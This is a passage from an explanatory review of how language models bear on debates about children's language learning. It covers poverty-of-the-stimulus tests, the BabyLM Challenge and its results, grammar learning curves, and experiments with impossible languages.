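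The models' most common answer differs from the correct one only in its first word. To choose correctly, a model must connect "did" with "try" at the other end of the sentence. A model could therefore fail because it has not learned this connection, rather than because it has learned the linear rule.

In a second, more direct test of the rule, the researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from real conversations. On new pairs of the same kind, the models almost always chose the correct first word. On sentences where the two rules give different results, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually chose the same word wherever it stood, which neither rule predicts. Training the models first on all the child-directed speech helped the LSTMs slightly and made the Transformers worse.

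Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner can predict child-directed speech well without generalising as children do. They think a hierarchical bias is the more likely explanation for children's success, because LSTMs and Transformers were the best general-purpose learners of text available. But they acknowledge that another learner without this bias might succeed. The amount of text they trained on was near the lower end of what a three-year-old has heard, and the text had no intonation, images or social context.

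The kinds of network that failed to learn hierarchical rules from CHILDES can learn them under other conditions. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi et al., 2026) lists several that earlier studies identified: more decisive examples, more deeply nested clauses, a different training objective, images alongside the text, and training that continues long after the model has begun to overfit.

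### Parasitic gaps

Linguists also cite cases other than yes/no questions. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" stands for the missing object of "with". Linguists call the missing position a gap. Some phrases, known as islands, cannot normally contain a gap. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy found that language models learn to predict gaps after words like "who", but not inside islands. They concluded that learners do not need innate knowledge of these patterns.

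In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested two exceptions to the island rule. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "talking to" is inside an island. Removing "you" creates a second gap and makes the sentence grammatical: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it depends on the second. The other exception is across-the-board movement, in which both halves of a phrase joined by "and" contain a gap. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" fills the second gap and makes it ungrammatical.

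Lan and colleagues gave seven models thousands of such sentences, each cut off after "annoy" or a similar verb, and checked whether the correct "soon" had a lower surprisal than the incorrect "you". GPT-3 was right for 40.9% of the parasitic gaps and 71.6% of the across-the-board sentences. No other model exceeded 18.1% on the parasitic gaps or 30.1% on the across-the-board sentences.

A model might have learned the pattern but still give "you" a higher probability than "soon" because "annoy you" is such a common phrase. The researchers therefore also used a more lenient test, which a model passes if "who" raises the probability of "soon" relative to "you". Suppose that after "I know who" the surprisal is 6 bits for "you" and 8 for "soon", while in a matching sentence with "that" it is 4 and 11. "You" is more probable both times, but by 2 bits instead of 7, so the model passes. Even on this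 test, only GPT-3 and GPT-J, trained on the equivalent of thousands of years of human input, had convincingly high scores.

Failure could be due to the models or to their training text. To separate these explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences with the two constructions to a Transformer's Wikipedia training text, which was about as long as a child's input over eight years, and retrained it. Its score on the lenient test rose from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement. They cautiously take this as support for the poverty of the stimulus, since the model could improve once its training text included the evidence. But they retrained it only once, and the added sentences had the same opening words and names as the test sentences, so some of the improvement may come from learning that template.

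The test sentences also had flaws. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, point out that "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which changes the structure of the sentence. When they removed the ambiguous items, GPT-2's score on the lenient test rose only from 68.8% to 72.9%. It reached 80% on ten new, cleaner items, too few for a reliable estimate. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) reports 87.9% on another set. GPT-4, a larger model, judged English parasitic gaps almost perfectly in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025).

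These results show that Lan and colleagues underestimated GPT-2. But GPT-2's training text is equivalent to about 730 years of human input, so the results do not show that a child could learn parasitic gaps in the same way.

### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test several of these cases together in models trained on a realistic amount of input. Its 4,500 minimal pairs cover yes/no questions, islands, binding and "wanna". Binding concerns what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" must refer to the girl. "Wanna" can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to go?"

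The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them transcribed speech. They removed the sentences that provide direct evidence for the correct rules from one version of the text, and kept a small share of these sentences in another, as in real speech to children.

Models trained on 10 million words with no direct evidence scored 63.6% on average, where chance is 50%. An earlier version of the paper reported 65.2%. Models trained with the direct evidence restored did no better, averaging 60.3%. Yang and colleagues infer that indirect evidence is more useful than the traditional argument assumes.

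Scores varied widely around the average. Models scored only about 55% on yes/no questions, and in the earlier version they did no better with 50 or 100 million words. The score on "wanna" in the earlier version was 80%, and without it the average falls from 65% to 60%. The "wanna" pairs in that version are also easy to get right for the wrong reason. For example, a model can choose "When do you wanna go?" over "Who do you wanna go?" by learning that "when" occurs with "go" more often than "who" does.

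Children improve much faster than the models. On binding, they go from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at six, whereas the models stayed at about 75% even with 100 million words. The figures are not directly comparable because the children acted out sentences or answered aloud, while the models only ranked pairs. The tasks differ most for yes/no questions, where 38% is a respectable result for a child who has to produce the whole question but would be worse than guessing for a model that chooses between two options.

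### Learners with stronger biases

If ordinary networks need more data than children, a learner with a stronger bias might need less. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi built such a learner in *One model for the learning of language* (2022). It looks for a short program that could have produced the strings it receives. It builds programs from basic operations such as joining two strings, making a random choice and having the program call itself.

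Suppose the learner receives "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". It could store the three strings, but a shorter program writes "a", optionally runs itself again, then writes "b". This program also produces "aaaabbbb", which the learner has not seen. As in the model by Perfors and colleagues, the prior favours short hypotheses and the likelihood favours those that fit the data. The learner worked out the pattern behind almost all of 74 artificial languages from small samples. Its bias towards short programs is not specific to language, but it makes nested structure easy to discover. However, searching through programs is slow, and these languages are far simpler than English.

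Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) gave a neural network a similar bias. They generated many small artificial languages from a Bayesian prior and had the network learn them one after another. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one from fewer examples. The final starting weights make some patterns easier to learn than others, without encoding any particular language. The network could then learn new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, and still train on millions of words of English. Its advantage over an ordinary network on child-directed speech was small.

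Simpler versions of this idea have had mixed results. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models first on piano music, artificial grammars or other patterned sequences, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these models needed about 60% as many tokens as a model without the extra stage to predict text equally well. But the models did not consistently do better on grammar tests, and additional English text helped far more.

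Yang and colleagues tried three biases on PoSH-Bench: early training on nested brackets, a preference for nearby words that fades during training, and attention that follows each sentence's phrase structure. The network with this third bias did best on general grammar tests. On PoSH-Bench it had a slight advantage, mainly on yes/no questions, but it came last in the earlier version of the paper. None of these biases has yet closed the gap with children.

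### What the results mean for innateness

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that large models learn grammar without the innate constraints that Chomsky considered necessary. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) are more moderate. They think language models show that learners can acquire grammar gradually from use, but that linguists still need theories of grammatical structure.

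Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Piantadosi that the central puzzle is how children learn from so little, and that models trained on vastly more text do not address it. Roni Katzir, a co-author of the study on parasitic gaps, also rejects language models as theories of human language. He and his colleagues object, among other things, that the models do not distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones. People in a hurry sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is", but they make this mistake less often when they have time. A model that gives "is" the higher probability has no second judgement that could correct the mistake.

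Bazin and colleagues conclude from their review that research on small models has neither refuted nor proved the poverty of the stimulus. Researchers could show that a rule is learnable from a child's input with one learner that succeeds without a relevant innate bias or an unfair advantage, but to show that it is unlearnable, they would have to rule out every such learner, including those nobody has built. Given the failures on CHILDES and PoSH-Bench, researchers have not yet shown that yes/no questions are learnable from text on a child's scale. These failures make unlearnability more plausible, especially when a model improves as soon as the missing evidence appears, but they cannot prove it.

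Researchers also have to decide which of a model's advantages over a child are unfair. Wilcox and colleagues accept training on text with spaces between the words, because they doubt that the spaces help much with grammar. They do not accept training on far more examples of a construction than a child hears. Large models may have another advantage, since their training text probably includes linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences and explain which ones are correct.

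## The BabyLM Challenge: training on a child's amount of words

The networks that failed to learn yes/no questions from CHILDES were standard designs built for much larger amounts of text. Other designs or training methods might learn more from the same input. Finding them is one purpose of the BabyLM Challenge, which a group of linguists and computer scientists has run every year since 2023. The organisers limit how many words each model can learn from and compare the models on the same tests.

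On the BabyLM website, the organisers describe small-scale training as a way to develop efficient methods that engineers could later use on larger models or on languages with little written text. They also hope that models trained on a human amount of language will be better models of human learners. Training on so little text is cheap enough for university groups to take part.

### Rules and training text

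The competition has two main tracks. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the Strict track and up to 10 million in the Strict-Small track. In the first edition, which Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced in *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge*, entrants in both tracks had to use the organisers' text. Since the second edition, they have been allowed to compile their own, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) explain in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*.

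The organisers still supply a standard corpus. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, list the contents of the current 100-million-word version:

| Source | Millions of words |
|---|---|
| CHILDES | 28.4 |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 25.5 |
| Film subtitles | 21.8 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15.3 |
| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 7.6 |
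| Telephone conversations | 0.2 |

CHILDES makes up about 29% of the text. For 2026, the organisers removed toxic passages after researchers found that the corpus contained more hateful and racist sentences than the text used to train some larger models.

Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition. Counting repeats, a model may process at most 100 million words during training in the Strict-Small track and at most a billion in the Strict track, which usually means ten passes through the text. In the 2024 competition, models that used more computation tended to score higher, which favoured well-funded groups. The organisers also considered it implausible that a child would hear the same input hundreds of times. They did not limit computation itself, partly because, by some estimates, the entries use no more of it than a child's brain does.

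Entrants must submit checkpoints as well as the finished model. They save one every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion, which makes 28 in the Strict track.

BLiMP has been one of the tests from the start. Others measure knowledge of the world, the ability to keep track of objects that move between boxes, and performance on language-understanding tasks after some extra training. In 2025 the organisers added tests of how closely models resemble people, including whether people take longer to read words to which the model assigns a low probability, whether the model inflects invented words as people do, and whether it learns words in the same order as children. Each year the organisers reveal some tests only shortly before the deadline, so that entrants cannot tune their models to them.

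### How GPT-BERT combines two ways of learning

Language models usually learn in one of two ways. A causal model, such as GPT-2, predicts each word from the words before it. A masked model, such as BERT, receives a text with some words hidden and predicts the hidden words from those on both sides. For example, in "The dog chased the cat", a causal model predicts "chased" from "The dog", while a masked model predicts it from both "The dog" and "the cat".

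GPT-BERT, which Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel introduced in *GPT or BERT* (2024), does both with a single set of weights. The main obstacle is that both kinds of model have an output at each position in the sentence, but they use different positions to make a prediction. A causal model predicts the next word from the output at "dog", while a masked model predicts the missing word from the output at the blank. Charpentier and Samuel moved the masked prediction one position to the left, so that it also comes from the output at "dog". The network can then be trained on both tasks in the same format, and researchers can use the finished model as either a causal or a masked model.

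GPT-BERT won both text tracks in 2024. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), it scored 81.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after training on 100 million. Both scores are below human accuracy, which is roughly 90% for individuals and 96% for pooled answers.

GPT-BERT may have succeeded for several reasons. A masked model has more context for each prediction, but it is trained to predict only the hidden words, which are between 15% and 30% of the text in the organisers' version of GPT-BERT. A causal model is trained to predict every word, so combining the two tasks gives the network more training from the same sentences. Another 2024 entry that combined both tasks also beat the organisers' baselines, the reference models they train for comparison. GPT-BERT also inherited an efficient design from ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, in which each layer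 can draw on all the earlier layers instead of just the one below.

Its training text may have helped too. Bazin and colleagues report that only a third of it came from the BabyLM corpus, and the rest from educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model. The 2024 challenge also set no limit on repetition, so we can't tell from the score how much the combined training contributed by itself.

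The organisers later trained three versions of GPT-BERT with ten passes through the standard corpus. One was trained almost entirely on causal prediction, one almost entirely on masked prediction, and one equally on both. When used as masked models in the Strict track, they averaged 62.0, 63.0 and 62.7 respectively on the language tasks. The balance therefore mattered little, although every version had some training on both kinds of prediction.

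### Results since 2023

The winners' BLiMP scores did not rise steadily. The table below shows the scores that Bazin and colleagues collected for the first three editions, along with the highest scores from two public rankings in 2026.

| Edition | Trained on up to 10 million words | Trained on up to 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80% (ELC-BERT) | 85% (ELC-BERT) |
| 2024 | 81% (GPT-BERT) | 86% (GPT-BERT) |
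| 2025, language-task winners | 71% (AMLM) | 77% (Simple Diffusion) |
| 2026, before the awards | 73% (September) | 81% (May) |

The limit on repetition probably explains much of the fall in 2025. But the organisers also rewrote the testing software that year and chose the winners on a wider range of tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 32 models entered in the 2025 competition. No entry in the Strict track beat the organisers' GPT-BERT models on the language tasks. The winner, Simple Diffusion, averaged 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT.

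*Mask and You Shall Receive* (Edman and Fraser, 2025) describes AMLM, a method in which the model learns by predicting hidden words. As training goes on, AMLM hides words the model predicts poorly more often and words it predicts well less often. In the Strict-Small track, it narrowly beat the baselines, scoring 58.3 against 57.3.

High scores on the language tasks did not guarantee human-like behaviour. Two versions of AMLM scored 58.3 and 58.0 on the language tasks, but 8.4 and 26.7 on human-likeness. Some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, but much worse on the language-understanding tasks.

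The 2026 rankings are similarly uneven. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading Strict-Small models on 8 September, before the workshop in Budapest. The top model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that designs and runs its own research experiments. It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, and the best model from another team averaged 41.80. The ten models scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, but only between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing yields 37.5%. A child who has heard 10 million words knows far more about how objects behave, but most of that knowledge does not come from language.

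Training on ten times as much text did not solve this problem. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5% on EWoK, another test of world knowledge, where guessing yields 50%. This is the highest score in the Strict track at the time of writing.

### Beyond English

The first three editions used only English, so it was unclear whether their lessons applied to other languages. For *BabyBabelLM* (2026), Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues collected text in 45 languages, aiming for the equivalent of 100 million English words in each. They reached that amount for some languages and only 10 million or 1 million words for others.

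The 2026 competition has a multilingual track based on this collection. Entrants train one model on English, Dutch and Chinese, and may divide 100 million words among the three languages as they like. The organisers adjust the word count for how much space each language needs to express the same content. A text that takes up 100 megabytes in English takes up about 105 in Dutch and 99 in Chinese. The organisers chose Dutch because it resembles English, and Chinese because it differs from both in structure and script.

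In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) report that their model ranked first in this track when they submitted it, averaging 52.4 compared with 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. Most of the improvement came from how they prepared the text. They joined short snippets into passages of 512 words, which raised the average on the public tests by about 6 points. They then had another language model shorten the passages, removing fillers such as "uh" and "you know", and translate them into Dutch and Chinese. This added almost 3 points. During training, the model received each passage in all three languages in a row, so one version could help it predict the next.

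The method suits the engineering aim better than the scientific one. Children hear many fillers such as "uh" and "you know", and they don't hear two translations after each conversation. The word limit also covers only the text that the helper model produces, not the much larger amount it was trained on.

Comparing languages with these corpora is also risky, because the corpora contain different kinds of text. Veitsman and colleagues list the share of conversation as 37% in English, 3% in Dutch and 79% in Chinese. Each language also has its own set of minimal pairs for testing. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best scores on these pairs in May 2026 were 80.8% for English, 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese. Because the texts and tests differ, the scores can't be used to tell which language is easiest to learn.

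### Teaching in order of difficulty

Adults speak to children in more complex sentences as the children get older. Many BabyLM teams have therefore tried training models on easy text before hard text, a method called curriculum learning. They sorted sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply phrases are nested. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025, but Bazin and colleagues find no consistent improvement from these hand-made orderings.

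Orderings based on the model's own progress have had larger effects. In one method, researchers order the training text by how much each piece influences the model's predictions. Parents adapt what they say to a child's progress, but they cannot measure the effect of every sentence in advance. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that one of the three leading approaches in a separate competition for Chinese also used a curriculum, although the competition's ranking cannot separate the effect of the ordering from that of the model's design.

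Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, tested a different kind of ordering. They trained some models on English, Dutch and Chinese mixed together throughout. Others received the same text, but began with one language alone and then continued with equal amounts of all three. The mixed order gave a higher average score in all 15 comparisons. When 80% of the text was English, for example, the mixed model scored 46.6 in Dutch and 44.4 in Chinese, while the model that began with English scored 40.8 and 40.2. The researchers trained each model only once, but the mixed order is unlikely to have come out ahead every time by chance.

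They also found that models trained mostly on one language could slightly outperform a model trained on equal amounts of all three. The largest advantage was only 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance with a single run of each model.

### Images and teachers

The organisers created separate tracks for models that learn from images or from a partner's responses, as children do, but dropped both in 2026. Few teams had entered them. No entry in the image track had beaten the organisers' baselines, and no entry in the interaction track had outperformed the entries in the Strict track.

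In the image track, half the training words were captions paired with pictures. The only entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, and the organisers' two image models averaged 54.7 and 55.8. A GPT-2 model trained on text alone scored 55.4, so the pictures gave no clear advantage.

This may be partly due to the design of the track. The organisers supplied numerical summaries of the images instead of the images, and researchers at the 2025 workshop argued that the summaries limited what the models could learn. They also found a better way to combine images with text, and their models did beat the baselines. The track therefore shows that captioned pictures are hard to use, but it is weak evidence about what sight contributes to a child's learning.

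In the interaction track, models could learn from a larger language model acting as a teacher. The 2025 winner completed stories during training. Llama graded each ending for coherence, readability and creativity, and the grades served as rewards. The model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, 4 points below the best text-only entry. Llama graded style, whereas a parent usually responds to what a child means. Entrants in the main tracks may now use images and teachers too, if they keep to the word limits.

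### Child-directed speech and Wikipedia

If the way adults talk to children makes grammar easier to learn, models should learn more from such speech than from the same amount of other text. Francesca Padovani and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training GPT-2 on 4.3 million words from either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Both models scored 61% on BLiMP. BLiMP might put the CHILDES model at a disadvantage because it contains words that adults rarely use with children, but both models also scored 61% on Zorro, a similar test limited to words common in child-directed speech. Steven Feng and colleagues had also found in 2024 that child-directed speech was not especially good training text.

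Other comparisons have had mixed results. On PoSH-Bench, replacing 10 million words of mostly spoken text with the same amount of Wikipedia lowered the score from 65% to 49%. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compared child-directed speech with Wikipedia in French and English. Child-directed speech helped with grammatical judgements when models learned only one language, but Wikipedia was consistently better for tasks about meaning.

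Bazin and colleagues argue that a good model of a child should benefit from input that resembles a child's. Since language models don't reliably benefit from it, they conclude that models and children learn differently. They suggest that children may respond to something transcripts leave out, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

Their conclusion depends on how much child-directed speech helps children, which is disputed. Some studies of English learners suggest that it helps a great deal and that overheard speech helps little, but Tsimane children learn their language with very little speech addressed to them. If children do not need child-directed speech, a model that gains nothing from it could still resemble them in this respect.

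### How childlike the training is

Bazin and colleagues also question whether BabyLM's training conditions resemble a child's. They first object that researchers have not agreed on what a realistic corpus would contain. Children hear stories as well as conversation, but nobody has established the right proportion of each, or whether words from a television should count as much as words from a parent. In practice, the proportions vary widely. Transcribed speech made up about 58% of the standard corpus but only 19% of the text used to train GPT-BERT in 2024. AMLM, the 2025 winner, had no child-directed speech in its training text.

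The organisers mainly restrict the amount of text because, as Charpentier and colleagues explain, they want to encourage new methods and find out why ordinary language models need so much data. This makes sense for a competition in efficient learning, but it means that a winning model shows what a learner can do with a certain number of words, which need not be the words a child hears.

Repetition is another problem, because a child hears a conversation once, while a BabyLM model can process its transcript ten times. The organisers originally set no limit on repetition because people remember what they hear and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about memory and that the organisers gave no evidence for it. The organisers have since accepted that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are unrealistic. The limit of ten is a compromise that still allows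 a model in the Strict track to process a billion words, about ten times the upper estimate for a whole childhood.

Bazin and colleagues also object to the use of masked models, which have won most of the text competitions. Children learn to produce sentences as well as understand them, but masked models are not designed to write a sentence from beginning to end. When predicting a word, they also use the words that come after it, which a listener would not yet have heard.

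This objection applies only partly to GPT-BERT, which can also work as a causal model. In the organisers' 2025 tests, the version trained mainly on causal prediction averaged 60.2 on the language tasks when it could use only earlier words, compared with 63.0 for the best masked result and 55.4 for an ordinary GPT-2. GPT-BERT therefore kept most of its advantage over GPT-2 when working from left to right. But some of this version's training was still masked, which gave it help from later words that a child would not have.

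Wilcox and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's organisers, acknowledge that the models do not yet learn by mechanisms plausible for people, but they argue that small models are useful for research on human language. Researchers can train many of them with different designs and use the successful ones to form hypotheses about how children learn. They can also change the training text and repeat the experiment, which would be far too expensive with a model trained on trillions of words.

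## Learning curves for grammar

Two models can finish training with the same BLiMP score after learning points of grammar in different orders. Researchers can plot a learning curve for each point by testing checkpoints saved during training. They have used these curves to study whether models learn grammar in the same order as children, and whether models learn human languages faster than invented ones that people supposedly could not acquire.

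### Three stages in children and models

Naama Friedmann, Adriana Belletti and Luigi Rizzi (2021) recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children, aged 18 to 71 months, at home and counted a structure as learned by a child if it appeared in that child's recording. On their account, children first produce simple sentences with a subject and a verb, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses, such as "that I saw" in "The boy that I saw sang".

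In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) looked for the same stages in language models. They trained 48 GPT-2 models on the same Wikipedia text, each with different starting weights and a different order of passages. Every 100 training steps, they tested each model on 96 probes, each a set of minimal pairs. By the end of training, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the probes. The models learned these 64 in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models.

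Only three probes had a clear counterpart in the children's data. They tested subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, questions and sentences with a relative clause. In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy on these probes passed 55% in the same order as the children's three stages.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three skills can be learned in only six orders. If all the models share an order for reasons unrelated to children, that order still has a one in six chance of matching the children's. Training 48 models shows that the order is reliable, but it doesn't make the match with children more convincing.

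Agreement is also an imperfect test of whether a model knows a structure. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by looking at the nearest noun, "lady", but this shortcut gives the wrong answer in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". When Evanson and colleagues looked only at sentences where the shortcut fails, the models never rose above chance for relative clauses and barely reached it for questions. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75%. The smaller models' apparent third stage therefore probably came from a shortcut.

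The order also depends on when a skill counts as learned. The researchers ranked all 64 probes by when a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. By this measure, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned, and a long-distance question pattern was among the first. The measure tends to give earlier ranks to probes that the models never learn well. A model that ends at 56% needs only 50.4% to count as having learned the skill, which is hardly better than guessing.

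The models learned the skills in parallel. Accuracy on 95% of the probes began to rise within the first 300 steps, but at different speeds, so some skills took longer to learn. The children's data cannot show whether children also learn in parallel. The recordings averaged 151 utterances, and a child who uses a relative clause once in 100 utterances has a 22% chance of producing none in a recording of that length. Even a complete record of a child's speech would miss any progress in understanding a structure before the child first uses it.

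### The same order in different models

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested whether the order in which a model learns grammar depends on its design. They trained GPT-2 models of two sizes, and another kind of Transformer, on about 3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. At each checkpoint, they measured accuracy on each of BLiMP's 67 types of minimal pair. They correlated one model's 67 scores with another's to see whether the same types were easy or hard for both.

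Because some models learn faster than others, the researchers compared them at equal perplexity instead of after an equal number of training steps. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so an average surprisal of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely words. At equal perplexity, the scores of the two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9. Models trained on different kinds of text, such as film subtitles or news, were less alike at first but became more similar as training continued.

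A neural model's overall score largely predicts which points of grammar it has learned. But a much simpler program that predicts each word from the four before it had different grammatical strengths and weaknesses, even when its overall score matched a neural model's.

Early in training, the GPT-2 models behaved much like programs that use only which words are nearby, not their order. Later they relied more on word order and on distant words. This may explain why accuracy on some types of pair began high and then fell. In one type, for example, a model can get every pair right by always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself". A model that stops using this shortcut can lose accuracy while its knowledge of grammar improves, so a falling curve does not necessarily mean the model is overgeneralising, as children do when they say "goed".

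The models' scores also became more like those of adults during training, but the correlation stayed below 0.5. That comparison is about what adults find difficult, not the order in which children learn.

The shared order has at least two possible causes, which Evanson and colleagues could not separate. Sentences with nested clauses are both rarer and more complex than simple sentences. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing how often each structure appears in the training text. If the models' learning order changed with the frequencies, a match between models and children might show only that both learn common structures first.

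### Curves from the BabyLM Challenge

Checkpoints submitted to the 2025 BabyLM Challenge show that abilities develop very differently from one another. The table summarises the curves that Charpentier and colleagues report and what researchers would have to measure in children for comparison.

| Test | Curve in models | Comparable curve for children |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Rises throughout training | Accuracy on the same points of grammar at each age |
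| Past tense of invented verbs | Flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then rises | Similarity to adults' preferred forms at each age |
| Tracking objects moved between boxes | Starts high, falls and recovers, mainly in the 100-million-word track | Accuracy in a similar game at each age |
| Predicting reading times | Barely changes | How much unexpected words slow readers at each age |

None of these curves is complete for children. For BLiMP, researchers have children's results on a few points of grammar, such as what "herself" can refer to. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, note that data on how children learn syntax are more limited in scope than the BLiMP results for models. The challenge has no children's results for the box task, and its reading times come from adults. A reading-time curve for children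 could not begin until they can read.

The best child data are for the past tense, from Berko's test with invented verbs, but even these can be compared only loosely with the models' results. A six-year-old, roughly the age of the children she tested, has heard an estimated 12 to 66 million words. The models began to improve after 10 to 50 million, so the estimate is too rough to show whether children start improving after fewer words. The scores also differ, because a model is scored on how well its preferences among forms such as "ved", "veeded" and "vode" match those of adults, whereas Berko counted how often children gave the expected form.

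Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the rise in past-tense scores may mark a change from memorising or overgeneralising to true generalisation, but they have not tested this. Testing it would require looking at what changes inside the model.

### Sudden improvements in syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, traced one such improvement to a change inside BERT, a masked model. Components of BERT called attention heads determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical links. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" with "ugly", and another might connect it with "builds".

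The researchers tested how well the strongest connections matched the grammatical links that linguists had marked in newspaper articles. In all three training runs, the match improved abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards.

The timing alone does not prove that the specialised heads caused the jump. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the quantity that training minimises:

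total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises the model for attending to these words. With this penalty, the specialised heads did not develop and the jump on BLiMP did not occur. With a negative λ, which rewards such attention, the model improved sooner but ended up worse at predicting text. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps helped the model later, though the advantage faded with longer training.

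The experiment is good evidence that this kind of model needs such heads to learn grammar. However, grammatically linked words are often the most useful for prediction, so the penalty may have harmed the model in other ways.

Sudden jumps can also be a product of the scoring. Suppose a model gradually moves from preferring the wrong sentence by 1 bit to preferring the right one by 1 bit. Its score on that pair still changes from wrong to right in one step. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a dispute over whether this explains most sudden improvements. Scoring does not seem to explain the jump that Chen and colleagues found, because it also appeared in measures that change continuously. They found similar curves in MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models that other researchers had trained.

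Kendiukhov also describes Catherine Olsson and colleagues' study of 34 Transformers. After training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, all those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. At the same time, they formed "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it.

These changes come far too late in training to predict when children learn grammar. Each of BERT's training steps covered 256 passages of 512 tokens, so its jump in grammar came after about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, many times what a child hears. Pinker's account of the past tense predicts sudden progress in children, but since a network can also improve suddenly, an abrupt change in a child's speech would not by itself show that the child had discovered a rule.

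### Can models learn impossible languages?

Learning curves have also become evidence in a dispute about what language models can reveal about people. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the constraints they believe the human mind places on language. For example, no known language has a rule that places a word by counting positions in the sentence. If models learn such languages as easily as English, their success with English is weak evidence about how people learn it.

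In *Mission* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim by altering the BabyLM text and training GPT-2 from scratch on each version. The table shows what the main alterations do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". The researchers usually moved tokens, but the examples use whole words.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | very He bookshelf cleans messy his |
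| Fixed shuffle, the same for all sentences of equal length | messy He bookshelf his cleans very |
| Local shuffle, the same within every group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even-odd shuffle, every second word first | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
| Counting rule, with the verb's ending four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

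In the last example, S replaces the ending of "cleans". The researchers compared this language with a control in which S comes directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". They trained five models on each language and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences at successive checkpoints.

Unaltered English had lower perplexity than the shuffled languages throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. Reversed English was much closer to its control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs. In a more specific test, S had lower surprisal in the control than in the counting languages. The models learned to expect S four words after the verb, but less well than directly after it.

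The random shuffle result is weak evidence about the learner. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, so a random order can add up to 6.9 bits of surprisal to a sentence even for a perfect model. The fixed and local shuffles avoid this problem because each English sentence has exactly one altered version, and anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. A perfect learner would therefore predict English and the altered language equally well, so GPT-2's difficulty with the altered language must come from how it learns.

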